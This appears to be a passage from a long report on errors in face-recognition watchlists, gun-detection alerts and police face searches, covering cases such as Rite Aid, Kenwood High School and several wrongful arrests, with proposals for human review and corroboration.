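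A blurry picture does more harm on the watchlist than at the door, where it mostly causes the software to miss people who are on the list. The software compares each watchlist picture with everyone who comes in, and if the picture lacks detail, it may find many of them similar.

That seems to be what happened at Rite Aid. One watchlist entry set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores in five days. Another, which staff in the Bronx added in May 2020, set off more than 1,000 alerts by July, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Staff recorded what happened after fewer than 3% of those alerts, and they chose "Bad Match" each time, but the entry stayed active.

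Rite Aid had no reliable count of its errors, because staff left about two thirds of all alerts unresolved between December 2019 and July 2020. They still recorded thousands of false matches in that period. A simple program could have found many more by checking for alerts on the same entry that were too close in time and too far apart for one person to have plausibly caused both. The FTC counted over 2,000 such alerts.

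Most entries on Rite Aid's watchlist came with the instruction "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused. Staff were supposed to call out the listed person's name first, but most entries had no name. Employees searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. In another case, they called the police about a Black woman, although they described the listed picture as "a white lady with blonde hair". About 60% of the stores with face recognition were in areas where white people were not the largest group, compared with about 20% of all Rite Aid stores.

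Rite Aid said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations. The company described the system as a pilot in a limited number of stores and said it had stopped using the system before the investigation began, according to Retail TouchPoints' *FTC Imposes 5-Year Ban on Rite Aid’s ‘Reckless’ Use*. It settled without admitting or denying the claims, so no court tested them. But many of the figures come from the system's records, so they are hard to dismiss.

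Besides the five-year ban, the FTC's *Decision and Order* made Rite Aid delete the pictures and any algorithms it had derived from them. If the company uses face recognition after the ban, or any other biometric security system on its customers before then, it must:

- have a reasonable basis for each entry and written standards for image quality
- review the list at least monthly and remove any sample linked to two or more wrong results
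- tell people in writing that it has listed them, why and for how long, unless safety or the nature of the incident prevents this
- acknowledge complaints within seven days and answer them within another 30
- test the system before using it and at least once a year afterwards
- delete biometric data within five years, with narrow exceptions

These duties would have caught most of the faults described in the complaint, but a monthly review is too slow for the worst entries. The picture that matched people in 130 stores set off 180 alerts a day, which could have added up to more than 5,000 in a month. The two-error rule also depends on staff recording errors, which Rite Aid's staff mostly didn't do.

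### Lists of people who pose no danger

A watchlist can also be accurate but have nothing to do with safety. In 2022 Madison Square Garden Entertainment, which runs several New York venues, barred lawyers whose firms were suing it and used face recognition to enforce the ban. That November, Kelly Conlon took her daughter's Girl Scout troop to a Christmas show at Radio City Music Hall. The system identified her and guards turned her away because her firm was suing a restaurant business connected to the company, although she had not worked on the case.

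The company argued that the ban would end when the case did and that lawsuits create an adversarial atmosphere. That atmosphere is a poor reason to keep a lawyer out of a Christmas show, though it might justify keeping her away from executives or staff who could be witnesses. New York's attorney general warned that the policy could discourage lawyers from taking on legitimate cases against the company.

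Officials in China did something similar with a list that people had accepted for a different reason. During the pandemic, a green health code on a person's phone let them travel and enter buildings, while a red one meant quarantine. In 2022 several rural banks in Henan province froze withdrawals, and depositors planned to protest in the provincial capital, Zhengzhou. Officials turned the depositors' codes red. An official inquiry found that this happened to 1,317 depositors, including 871 who were not in the city and had only scanned a Zhengzhou check-in code that someone had sent them. The authorities punished five officials.

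Stations and buildings already turned away anyone with a red code, so the officials didn't have to build anything or persuade any guards. The more places enforce a list, the more tempting it is to add people for reasons unrelated to its purpose.

### Rules for admitting an entry

A list's owner can prevent most of these errors before an entry becomes active. The numbers below are suggestions, and a small shop may need simpler versions.

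1. Write down what the list is for, and reject entries that don't serve that purpose. "Violence or theft on our premises" would have excluded Conlon. The system should also record who added each entry, so that nobody can quietly add a critic.
2. Set a standard of evidence. For theft, this could be footage or a witness showing that the person took an item and left without paying, plus a check of the till records. Long and Horan would both have passed that check. Keep the evidence for as long as the entry lasts, so that the accused person can challenge it.
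3. Test the picture. Staff can compare it with a few thousand faces of consenting volunteers and reject it if it matches any of them. British police should also use the most recent or suitable image they have, according to the College of Policing's *Watchlist*.
4. Require a second approval from someone who watches the footage and doesn't report to the person who made the accusation. This takes time, and a violent customer may come back the same evening. A shop could therefore let a new entry go live for 48 hours with an instruction only to watch the person, and delete it if nobody approves it by then.
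5. Limit where the entry goes. A first theft of £10 might stay with the shop that reported it, while a threat with a knife could justify warning the whole area.
6. Give every entry an expiry date that suits the offence, after which the software deletes it unless someone makes a fresh case for keeping it.
7. Suspend an entry automatically after two false matches, or after alerts in two places that are too far apart for one person to have reached in time. If the person is dangerous, staff can restore the entry with a better picture.
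8. Audit a random sample. If an outsider checks the original evidence for 300 entries and finds no errors, the share of bad entries is probably below 1%, by the same 3/*n* rule as before. The auditor should also check a sample of entries that recently triggered alerts, since these are the ones most likely to have got someone stopped.

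## Having staff check a live alert before they act

Even a well-kept watchlist produces some false matches, so the person on camera depends on whoever checks the alert to catch a mistake before anyone acts. That reviewer usually has a few seconds to look at two pictures or a short clip, along with the system's assessment of what they show.

Reviewers can only catch errors that are visible in the image. They can easily see that the software has matched a woman with a man, but not that a shop listed the wrong customer, because the faces match. They also never see the threats that the software misses, because these trigger no alert. In January 2025, a 17-year-old shot and killed a classmate at Antioch High School in Nashville. The school had gun detection software, but he was too far from the cameras for it to detect his weapon, according to The Washington Post's *A school locked down after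 AI flagged a gun* (2025).

### Comparing two strangers' faces

Most people are poor at comparing the faces of strangers, even though they can recognise a friend in a bad photograph. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave 376 volunteers 12 pairs of photographs chosen to be difficult and asked, with no time limit, how sure they were that each pair showed the same person. Some volunteers saw no labels. The others saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people", supposedly the decision of a computer or of another human. Each pair carried one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the rest.

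| Label on the pair | Same-person pairs accepted | Different-person pairs wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% |

A live alert always comes with the label "same person", so the second row is the relevant one for someone like Ruth. The labels had the same effect whether they supposedly came from a computer or a human.

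The label could have made people look less carefully, or it could have made them accept a weaker resemblance. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse such judgments, separates the two. Let *H* be the share of same-person pairs that people accept and *F* the share of different-person pairs. The function *z* converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve:

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

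criterion = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

Sensitivity measures how well people distinguish pairs of faces that match from pairs that don't, and the criterion measures how much resemblance they require to call a pair a match. Sensitivity was 1.24 with the "same" label and 1.38 with the "different" label, a difference small enough to be chance. The criterion fell from 0.27 to 0.05. People could still see the differences between the faces but required less resemblance, so telling staff to concentrate probably won't fix the problem.

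Such a check is still useful. Suppose a detector raises 100 alerts, 80 of which are correct. At the rates in the second row, reviewers would confirm 58 of the correct alerts and five of the wrong ones, which raises precision from 80% to 92%. They would also wrongly dismiss 22 alerts for people who are on the list.

### What more time buys

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave an answer, saw a simulated recognition system's answer, then answered again. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

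People were right about 65.3% of the pairs on their own and about 78.9% with the system's help. Even with help, they did much worse than if they had copied the system every time. Extra time made little difference, as final accuracy was 77.6% after two seconds and 79.8% after ten.

On pairs the system got wrong, the share of correct answers fell by between 31% and 45% once participants had seen the system's answer. Participants who had been guessing switched to the wrong answer a third of the time, compared with 7% for those who had been sure. There were only two such pairs at each speed, so the experiment can't really settle whether hurrying people makes them accept more errors.

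These results may not justify dropping the human check, because the participants had only photographs to go on and many had probably never done such a task before. A guard can also notice that someone is the wrong height, or ask their name. People add least to good software when they compare faces, so a check that consists only of comparing faces makes poor use of them. According to SmarterArticles, Facewatch's planned police alerts would go out in an average of four seconds, which leaves hardly any time to check anything else.

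Experience doesn't necessarily make staff better at matching faces. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which passport officers and supermarket cashiers did no better than untrained people. Specialist facial examiners and "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional talent for faces, do much better. An operator would therefore do well to test its staff on pairs of faces and have those who score highest check the alerts.

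### When errors are rare

Most face-matching experiments use equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, but almost every alert that staff check in a police van is correct. In the Metropolitan Police's figures for the year to September 2025, only about one alert in 200 was false. Mueller and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people missed a quarter of the non-matching pairs when these made up half the total, but nearly half of them when they made up a tenth. Staff are therefore less likely to notice a detector's mistakes when it makes fewer of them.

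In their own experiments, Mueller and colleagues used a real recognition system, and only 10% of the face pairs were non-matching. Some participants saw the system's similarity score, and others saw only its verdict, "match" or "mismatch". The two groups were equally accurate, but those who saw only the verdict were more inclined to answer "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found that the computer also has more influence when a face is hard to see.

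Gun detection has the opposite problem, because staff who have cancelled hundreds of alerts in a row may well cancel one for a real gun. Baltimore County's schools have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police, according to The Baltimore Banner. Some of the rest may not have been software errors, since a toy gun might not require a call either.

### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

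On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) is the source for the times below.

- **7:04 p.m.** Omnilert's software flags a possible gun in Allen's hand and issues an alert.
- **7:05 to 7:06 p.m.** The school district's head of safety, a safety manager and a police liaison officer review the alert and cancel it.
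- **7:17 p.m.** The principal, Kate Smith, who hasn't seen the cancellation, reports the alert to the police officer assigned to the school. Because it is after school hours, the officer calls the local precinct.
- **7:23 p.m.** The first police officer arrives, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

Officers then pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him, but found no weapon. "The first thing I was wondering was, was I about to die?" he said later (Tsui and Sottile, *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*).

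Two teams had checked the picture. Omnilert's reviewers looked first and forwarded it within seconds because it "closely resembled a gun being held", a company spokesman told The Baltimore Banner. The district's team then correctly decided in two minutes that it did not show a gun, but this finding was not communicated properly.

Maryland's inspector general for education found that the alert had gone to 15 people, ten of them in the police. Smith opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general thought that zooming in on a phone could cause someone to overlook the text cancelling the alert. Smith said she had tried to contact safety staff and noticed the cancellation only after police told her they had cleared the grounds, The Baltimore Banner reported.

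The warning also became more certain as people passed it on. A report of a picture that might show a gun had become a report of a person with a weapon by the time the officers drew theirs. Afterwards the officers looked at the picture together, and several concluded that it looked more like a bag, according to WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*. Checking the picture took moments, and doing so on the way might have spared Allen the handcuffs.

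Omnilert said "the process functioned as intended: to prioritize safety and awareness through rapid human verification", and the district's superintendent also said that the program had done what it was supposed to do. Omnilert's statement is a fair description of the district's two-minute review but a poor one of the whole evening, because Omnilert's reviewers had verified a bag of crisps as a gun.

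The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train senior staff and police twice a year. The district had said administrators received training before the system went live, but investigators couldn't confirm this because nobody produced attendance logs. The district accepted the recommendations and retrained all administrators in November 2025, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. Administrators with concerns must now contact a senior official in the district's central office directly. Training will help, but a principal who believes there is a gunman outside may forget it, so switching from texts to the app probably matters more.

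The inspector general found no racial bias, noting that the software analyzes objects, not race. That isn't conclusive, since error rates can differ between groups even when software ignores race. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, also raised a question that examining the software can't answer: whether the principal would have reported the alert if Allen and his teammates, who are Black, had been white.

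On 17 November 2026 Allen and three friends sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials, according to *Omnilert Litigation*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee, the civil rights group representing them. They allege that police handcuffed all four. They also accuse school officials of using the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts", in a complaint quoted in Griffith's *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (2026). The system was still running at Kenwood when they sued, according to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

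In Charles County, also in Maryland, only the security team receives Omnilert's alerts, because "principals are not security experts", the county's director of school safety, Jason Stoddard, told The Baltimore Banner. He can then send a principal a picture of the pupil and ask who it is. Stoddard said the county had had no false positives, but this is hard to compare with Baltimore County's record because Charles County has far fewer pupils and may count false positives differently.

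### A clarinet in Florida

On 9 December 2025, a boy at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, walked down a corridor holding his clarinet like a rifle. He was wearing camouflage and a tactical vest for a themed dress-up day, according to News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet* (2025). The school's ZeroEyes detector flagged him, and the school went into lockdown. ZeroEyes says its trained employees, with military or police experience, review every alert before it goes out.

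Police arrived within minutes. While an officer was searching the classrooms, dispatchers looked at the image again and told him the rifle might be a band instrument. He found the boy among students hiding in the band room and took no further action. The correction worked because it reached the officer before he acted. At Kenwood, the district's cancellation was far quicker, but it never reached the officers on their way to the school.

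ZeroEyes denies that it made a mistake. Its co-founder Sam Alaimo told The Washington Post that it was better to send police than not, and that schools want an alert "if you have a fraction of a doubt". The costume makes this more reasonable, since a man with a rifle might look much the same. But if reviewers forward every doubtful picture, the police learn very little from their approval. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union expects reviewers to err towards seeing a gun when they believe that every second matters. In an honest alert, the reviewer would have reported a long object that they couldn't identify.

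### The wrong man in Sainsbury's

Staff at the Elephant and Castle branch of Sainsbury's removed Warren Rajah after an alert that had correctly matched another customer. According to SmarterArticles, three members of staff walked up to Rajah, and one looked back and forth between her phone and his face before nodding to the others. They took his shopping and told him to leave. The Independent reports that he had to send Facewatch a copy of his passport and a photo of himself to prove that he wasn't on the watchlist. Sainsbury's apologised and offered him a £75 voucher.

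The employee did compare the faces, but the software had already sent an alert that an offender was in the shop, which encouraged staff to find one. Her task was harder than that of the volunteers in the experiments because she also had to work out which customer the alert was about.

After a later case at another branch, Sainsbury's said that a trained manager reviews every match, according to Asian Trader. That review can't protect a customer whom the system hasn't matched. Rajah told Eastern Eye that, however perfect the technology is, "it still relies on there to be human intervention". The guard first needs the picture the camera has just taken, to find the customer wearing the same coat. The guard then needs the older watchlist picture to compare the faces.

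### Does a weak check do more harm than none?

Ben Green, an American researcher who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks rules that require human checks can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argues that the evidence shows people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them. In his view, the rules then make flawed systems look safe enough to use and shift the blame for failures from those who bought or built the system to the employee who checks it. Before using an algorithm, Green would have an agency justify its use, show by experiment that the proposed human check works, and submit both the justification and the evidence for public review.

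In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price agree that simply adding a person often fails. But they point out that besides correcting errors, people can slow a process down, take responsibility for it, or treat the person affected with some dignity. They argue that lawmakers should decide what the person is there to do and provide the conditions needed to do it. In a paper the same year, Johann Laux, who studies the regulation of AI, accepts that human overseers are unreliable but argues for designing institutions around distrust of them, much as democracies do with officials.

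Omnilert and the superintendent both defended the system at Kenwood by pointing to human verification, the kind of reassurance Green warns about. But three people there recognised a false alarm within two minutes, and nobody would have come for Allen if those three had had a better way to pass on their decision. The case for a human check is strongest when the reviewer has real authority to call off the response and the operator can show how often reviewers are right. An operator that can't show this shouldn't count the check as a safeguard when it decides what an alert may trigger.

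### Building the check and its cancellation

The reviewer should look at the original image and record an answer before the screen shows the system's score. For a face, the screen should show the live picture and the watchlist picture side by side at full size. For a gun, it should show the uncropped frame and a few seconds of video from before and after. In Hua's experiment, people also answered first and still deferred to the system, so the software should keep the first answer and send the alert to a second person if the reviewer changes it.

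A confidence score also needs to be explained to the staff who review the alert. Omnilert's software gave a 90% confidence score to its detection of a gun on Allen, according to the students' complaint, but fewer than one in 100 of the district's alerts needed the police. A reviewer would learn more from a line such as "of the last 1,000 alerts here, six needed a police response".

Before anyone holds a person or sends armed officers, a second reviewer should check the alert without knowing what the first one decided. Howard and colleagues suggest a similar process, in which examiners decide independently of the algorithm and a third party combines the results. The EU will require two people to confirm some face identifications. In the example of 100 alerts, suppose the second reviewer doesn't know that the software found a match, and so performs like the volunteers without labels. Together,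 the two reviewers would confirm about 40 of the 80 right alerts and only one of the 20 wrong ones.

Losing half the correct alerts is a serious drawback, so a second reviewer makes sense for arrests and armed responses but not when a guard only wants to ask a question. The benefit would also be smaller in practice, because a lookalike who fools one reviewer is likely to fool the next. Two reviewers who work for the same supplier may also share a bias that comes from fear of missing a gun.

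Reviewers also need a "cannot tell" button. In Howard's experiment, the labels moved some answers from "not sure" to "somewhat certain" that the faces matched, and a screen that offers only "match" and "no match" would force unsure reviewers to pick one. If a reviewer answers "cannot tell", nobody should approach or hold the person because of that alert. A clearer picture can still trigger a new one.

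Every alert then has one status at any moment:

| Status | Who sets it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Under review | The detector | Only the reviewers see it |
| Confirmed | The reviewer, or two separately for a serious restriction | Responders receive the image, the location and any remaining doubt |
| Cannot tell | Any reviewer | The alert closes and nobody acts against the person |
| Cancelled | Any reviewer, or an officer at the scene | Everyone who received the alert gets the cancellation in the same way, and stops |

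At Kenwood the whole review took two minutes, and police took six to arrive once the principal had reported the alert. A dispatcher can send officers towards the school while the review is going on, so a school worried that there could be a gunman outside doesn't have to wait for two reviews before police set off. The officers must know that nobody has confirmed a gun, and they should ask for the current status before they approach anyone. If they can't get an answer, they can still watch from a distance, look at the image themselves and act on what they see.

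The Lawyers' Committee recommends that cancellations appear automatically in the police dispatch system and that no one override a cancellation unless designated reviewers agree. It also wants officers to know when a call began with an AI alert, which might have led the officers at Kenwood to ask to see the picture first.

People who receive a forwarded alert also need to see whether it has been cancelled. The students' lawyers say Smith sent the school's police officer a screenshot, which doesn't update when the alert's status changes. The alert should therefore be a link to a page that shows its current status, and the word "cancelled" should cover the image as soon as a reviewer rejects it, even if someone has already zoomed in. With that design, a screenshot taken at 7:17 and sent to the police would have had "cancelled" written across it.

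## Using a computer match as grounds for a stop or arrest

A detective who searches a database for a face from old footage usually has weeks to check a match, while a guard may have only seconds to check a live alert. Police in Florida had eight months to check a match to Robert Dillon before they arrested him. American police have still arrested innocent people after such searches, often because they treated a resemblance as an identification and then found evidence that seemed to confirm it.

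### A search nearly always finds someone

A retrospective search usually ranks the pictures in a database by how much they resemble the suspect and returns the top of the list. Unless the operator has set a minimum score, as operators of live systems do, the search returns faces even when none is a close match. If the culprit's picture isn't in the database, everyone on the list is innocent.

Let *q* be the chance that the culprit is in the database, and *r* the chance that the search ranks him first if he is there. The chance that the top result is the culprit is *q* × *r*. If half of culprits are in the database and the software ranks 80% of those first, the top result is right 40% of the time. A blurry picture lowers *r*, and *q* may be lower if the culprit is from another state.

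Large databases also contain many lookalikes. Florida's shared police system held over 38.5 million images in 2022, according to ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), the lawsuit it filed for Dillon. Suppose only one stranger in a million looks enough like the culprit to score 85% or more. If every image showed a different person, about 38 strangers would reach that score. Even if the culprit also reached it, a person picked at random from everyone who did would have less than a 3% chance of being the culprit.

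A search score, like the score on a live alert, measures how similar two pictures are. It is not a probability, so 85% does not mean an 85% chance of guilt. Some systems give a number up to 1,000 instead of a percentage. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office in Florida called the score "a probability rating of how similar the patterns are", according to Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case*. This description is muddled, because the software has already measured the similarity and the uncertainty is about whether the two pictures show the same person.

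### How a line-up repeats the error

After a face search, police often show a witness the top candidate's picture alongside pictures of five "fillers", people who look like the candidate and are known to be innocent. In an ordinary line-up, an innocent suspect may look no more like the culprit than the fillers do. An innocent person found by a face search probably looks more like the culprit than they do, because the software picked him out of millions for that resemblance. A witness who chooses the face closest to her memory will therefore tend to choose him.

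Suppose witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 6% of the time. Being picked then multiplies the odds of guilt by ten. If an innocent suspect would be a lookalike, whom witnesses pick 40% of the time, being picked multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Starting from the 40% chance above, a pick would raise the probability of guilt to 87% in the first case but only 50% in the second. These numbers are invented, but a pick is certainly weaker evidence when an innocent suspect would look like the culprit. A second witness also adds less than usual, because the same resemblance can fool both.

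### Fifteen known arrests

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home in January 2020 over watches stolen from a shop. A search had matched poor security footage with his old driving licence photograph, and a security contractor who had seen only the footage then picked him out of a line-up. Police held him for about 30 hours.

Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may not arrest someone based only on a face search, or on a search followed directly by a line-up. They need independent evidence linking the person to the crime before they hold a line-up. The city also agreed to train its officers and review cases going back to 2017. Indiana has since put a similar protection into law, according to Yu and Wessler of the ACLU.

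By June 2026, the ACLU knew of 15 people whom American police had wrongfully arrested after face searches (*Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition*, 2026). In more than half the cases, a witness had picked the wrong person from a line-up. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives a lower count of at least nine by March 2026.

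Both counts include only cases that became public. Wessler believes the real number is much higher, because police often don't tell defence lawyers or judges that they ran a search, according to A&E Crime + Investigation's *AI Sent an Innocent Grandma to Jail for 5 Months* (2026). But Florida's system alone handles over 8,000 searches a month, so the known wrongful arrests are a tiny fraction of searches. It would be fairer to compare them with arrests that followed a search, but few forces publish that number.

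Most of those arrested were Black, though Dillon is white. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* notes that the best algorithms now show very small differences between groups. That does little to help people whose local police use an older algorithm.

### Robert Dillon and the regular customer

In November 2023 a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave with him. Dillon, a crab fisherman in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away, gives the following account in his lawsuit. An officer used his phone to photograph the security footage on a computer screen. The picture was low-resolution and showed a face partly in shadow and turned to one side. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a search and reported "a 93% match on facial features" with Dillon.

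The restaurant's manager had told the investigator, Scott O'Connell, that the suspect was a regular customer, so older footage might have shown his face more clearly. The suspect also seemed to have ordered online or through an app, so McDonald's might have had his payment details. Dillon alleges that O'Connell pursued neither lead. The manager's remark should also have made O'Connell seriously doubt that Dillon was the suspect, because Dillon would have had to travel 300 miles for each visit.

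O'Connell phoned Dillon, who said that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. An analyst then checked number-plate reader records covering three days around the incident and found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county. The evidence was starting to suggest that Dillon was the wrong man, although he could have used another car.

The manager had been busy that night and hadn't heard everything the suspect said. She picked Dillon out of six photographs and wrote that she was 100% sure. Nobody showed the photographs to the girl. The warrant application included the 93% score and the manager's choice, but left out Dillon's denial, the plate search and the fact that the suspect was a regular. Police arrested Dillon in August 2024 and held him overnight. Prosecutors dropped the charges 59 days after the arrest.

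Jacksonville Beach police said only that issuing a warrant is "solely" the prosecutors' decision. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, said he would "probably kick you out of my office" if an officer offered a face search as probable cause. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the database, said results are "never 'matches'" and that its training makes this clear, according to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology led to wrongful arrest* (2026). It said any officer who makes an arrest solely because of a search result is the only one liable.

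Jacksonville Beach already had a policy that treated results as leads and required officers to make their "own identity determination". But the policy didn't explain what that meant, and an officer could easily think a line-up was enough.

### Jalil Richardson and the two witnesses

In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville unknowingly bought a stolen car from someone he had met at a supermarket. The sheriff's office ran the supermarket's footage through face recognition, which gave an 85% score for Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina. Richardson learned there was a warrant for his arrest when he called the police to his home about something else, according to Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him his freedom*.

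Richardson spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and another 53 in Jacksonville, according to Lancaster's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). Prosecutors dropped the case in May 2026, after his lawyer produced time sheets showing he was at work in North Carolina, nearly 400 miles away, during the sale. By then, Richardson says, he had lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children.

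Police never checked with Richardson's employer whether he had been at work that day. Detectives may be reluctant to do this before an arrest, in case the employer warns the suspect. That reason no longer applied once Richardson was in a cell in North Carolina, and a phone call then could have spared him most of the 86 days.

The sheriff's office disputes that this was an AI error. It told Action News Jax that the search only suggested a suspect, and that the buyer and his brother then picked Richardson out of line-ups held at different times. Each had spent about half an hour with the seller. Two such witnesses would normally make a strong case, but both chose a man who was in another state, most likely because the software had found someone who looked like the seller. Prosecutors said the 85% match and the two identifications were enough for probable cause, but Richardson's resemblance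 to the seller could explain all three.

### Angela Lipps and the fake ID

In spring 2025 a woman used a fake military ID to take thousands of dollars from banks in Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo, who had a similar case, ran the photograph from a fake ID through Clearview AI, a service that has collected billions of pictures, many from the internet. The search returned a match to Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee who says she had never been to North Dakota.

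Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched for a match for the woman in the security footage, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). The chief, Dave Zibolski, pointed out that the person using a fake ID might not be the person in its photograph. The software may have identified the photograph correctly. West Fargo's police had the same result and decided they didn't have enough evidence to charge anyone.

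US Marshals arrested Lipps on 14 July 2025, and she was in custody for 163 days, until Christmas Eve. Fargo police say the Tennessee arrest was for a probation violation and that they don't know how much of her jail time there resulted from their case. But North Dakota then held her for about eight weeks, and for the first five the detective didn't know she was there, according to FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*.

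KVRR's *Fargo city leaders prepare for possible lawsuit over mistaken identity* reported that her defence lawyer found bank records placing her at home in Tennessee. Police could have obtained those records before seeking a warrant. Wessler said police also had the culprit's fingerprints and DNA.

Zibolski admitted errors and apologised to the community, but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. She is suing the city and a detective for $10 million. Fargo has asked the court to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

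Fargo's temporary rules after the case required a commander to approve each search and allowed only state or federal agencies to run it, according to Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026). A commander might notice that a detective has submitted the wrong picture, but a state database can still return a lookalike, as Clearview can.

### What American judges have made of it

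In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio sue a detective who had allegedly relied only on a face match to arrest him over a fraudulent cheque. Osorio was elsewhere when the culprit presented it. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also found good reason to believe that the warrant would have been refused if the detective had explained more fully how Osorio was identified.

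Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff in 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, after a face search and a line-up. Another federal judge called the arrest troubling but dismissed her suit because her lawyer hadn't shown that the officer lacked probable cause, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025). The ACLU (2024) had argued in that case that a witness identification based solely on a face search is inherently suggestive. Under the two rulings, a match alone may not justify an arrest, but a line-up can make the same arrest much easier to defend, even if it adds almost no evidence.

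### Matches made on the street

Officers who get a match during a stop have less time to investigate, but they can check any identification the person is carrying, which helps only if they are willing to believe it. In 2023 a casino in Reno, Nevada, mistook Jason Killinger for a man it had banned, and a police officer arrested him despite his valid driving licence. Fingerprints later confirmed his identity. The ACLU and the Innocence Project have taken up his case (Burt, 2026, *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR*). Officers in London also threatened to arrest Shaun Thompson despite his proof of identity.

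US immigration officers have used a phone app called Mobile Fortify since 2025. An officer points the phone at someone's face, and the app searches government photographs and returns a possible name and immigration record. That year Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said officials had called a match a "definitive" determination of a person's status, which officers could trust over a birth certificate.

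Treating the app's face match as conclusive would be a serious mistake even if the matching were perfect, because the record it finds may be out of date. The person may have since become a citizen, for example. The app also makes matching errors. In an Oregon case that came to light in January 2026, it returned two different names for the same woman, so at least one was wrong. An officer should treat a match as a reason to ask a question, which a birth certificate might answer.

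A correct match can also cause trouble for someone who isn't suspected of anything. The AI Incident Database's *Facial recognition technology* lists an allegation from January 2026 that a Border Patrol agent near Minneapolis told a legal observer that facial recognition had identified her. Three days later she reportedly lost her membership in Global Entry, a scheme for faster border checks.

Number-plate readers have led to armed stops for several different reasons:

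- In San Francisco in 2009, a reader mistook a 3 for a 7 on Denise Green's plate. Police handcuffed her at gunpoint, although she was driving a dark red Lexus and the stolen vehicle was a grey truck.
- In California in 2018, deputies drew their guns on Brian Hofer because his hire car was still listed as stolen. The police had already recovered it.
- In Aurora, Colorado, in 2020, officers held a woman and four girls at gunpoint, and handcuffed some of them, over a plate number that belonged to a stolen motorcycle from Montana. The city later paid $1.9 million.

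Officers could have prevented the San Francisco and Aurora stops by comparing the plate, the state and the vehicle with the alert. In Green's case, an appeals court ruled in 2014 that a jury could find the stop unlawful because the officer hadn't checked the plate himself. Hofer's car would have passed that check, so a dispatcher also needs to ask the force that made the entry whether the vehicle is still missing. Officers can follow the vehicle at a distance while they wait.

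### The police case for leads

Police argue that a face search is valuable because it gives detectives somewhere to start. In 2018, police used one to identify a gunman who had killed five people at the Capital Gazette newspaper in Maryland and refused to give his name. He was already in custody, so they didn't need the match to justify an arrest.

James O'Neill, then New York's police commissioner, wrote in 2019 that detectives had requested 7,024 searches in 2018, which produced possible matches in 1,851 cases and led to 998 arrests. Analysts returned no match in about three quarters of cases, which is encouraging because a unit that always supplied a name would often supply the wrong one. But the number of arrests doesn't show how many of those people were guilty, or how many the police would have found anyway.

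Even police who favour the technology accept limits on what a match can prove. A model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) credits it with improving investigations and public safety, but does not treat a match alone as probable cause. Adam Schwartz of the digital rights group EFF told Action News Jax that the technology is too dangerous for police to use at all, and more than 20 American jurisdictions have banned police from using it. A ban would prevent these wrongful arrests, but police would also lose leads in murder cases. Where police keep using the searches, a match with a 40% chance of being right is well worth investigating but falls far short of justifying jail.

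### What counts as corroboration

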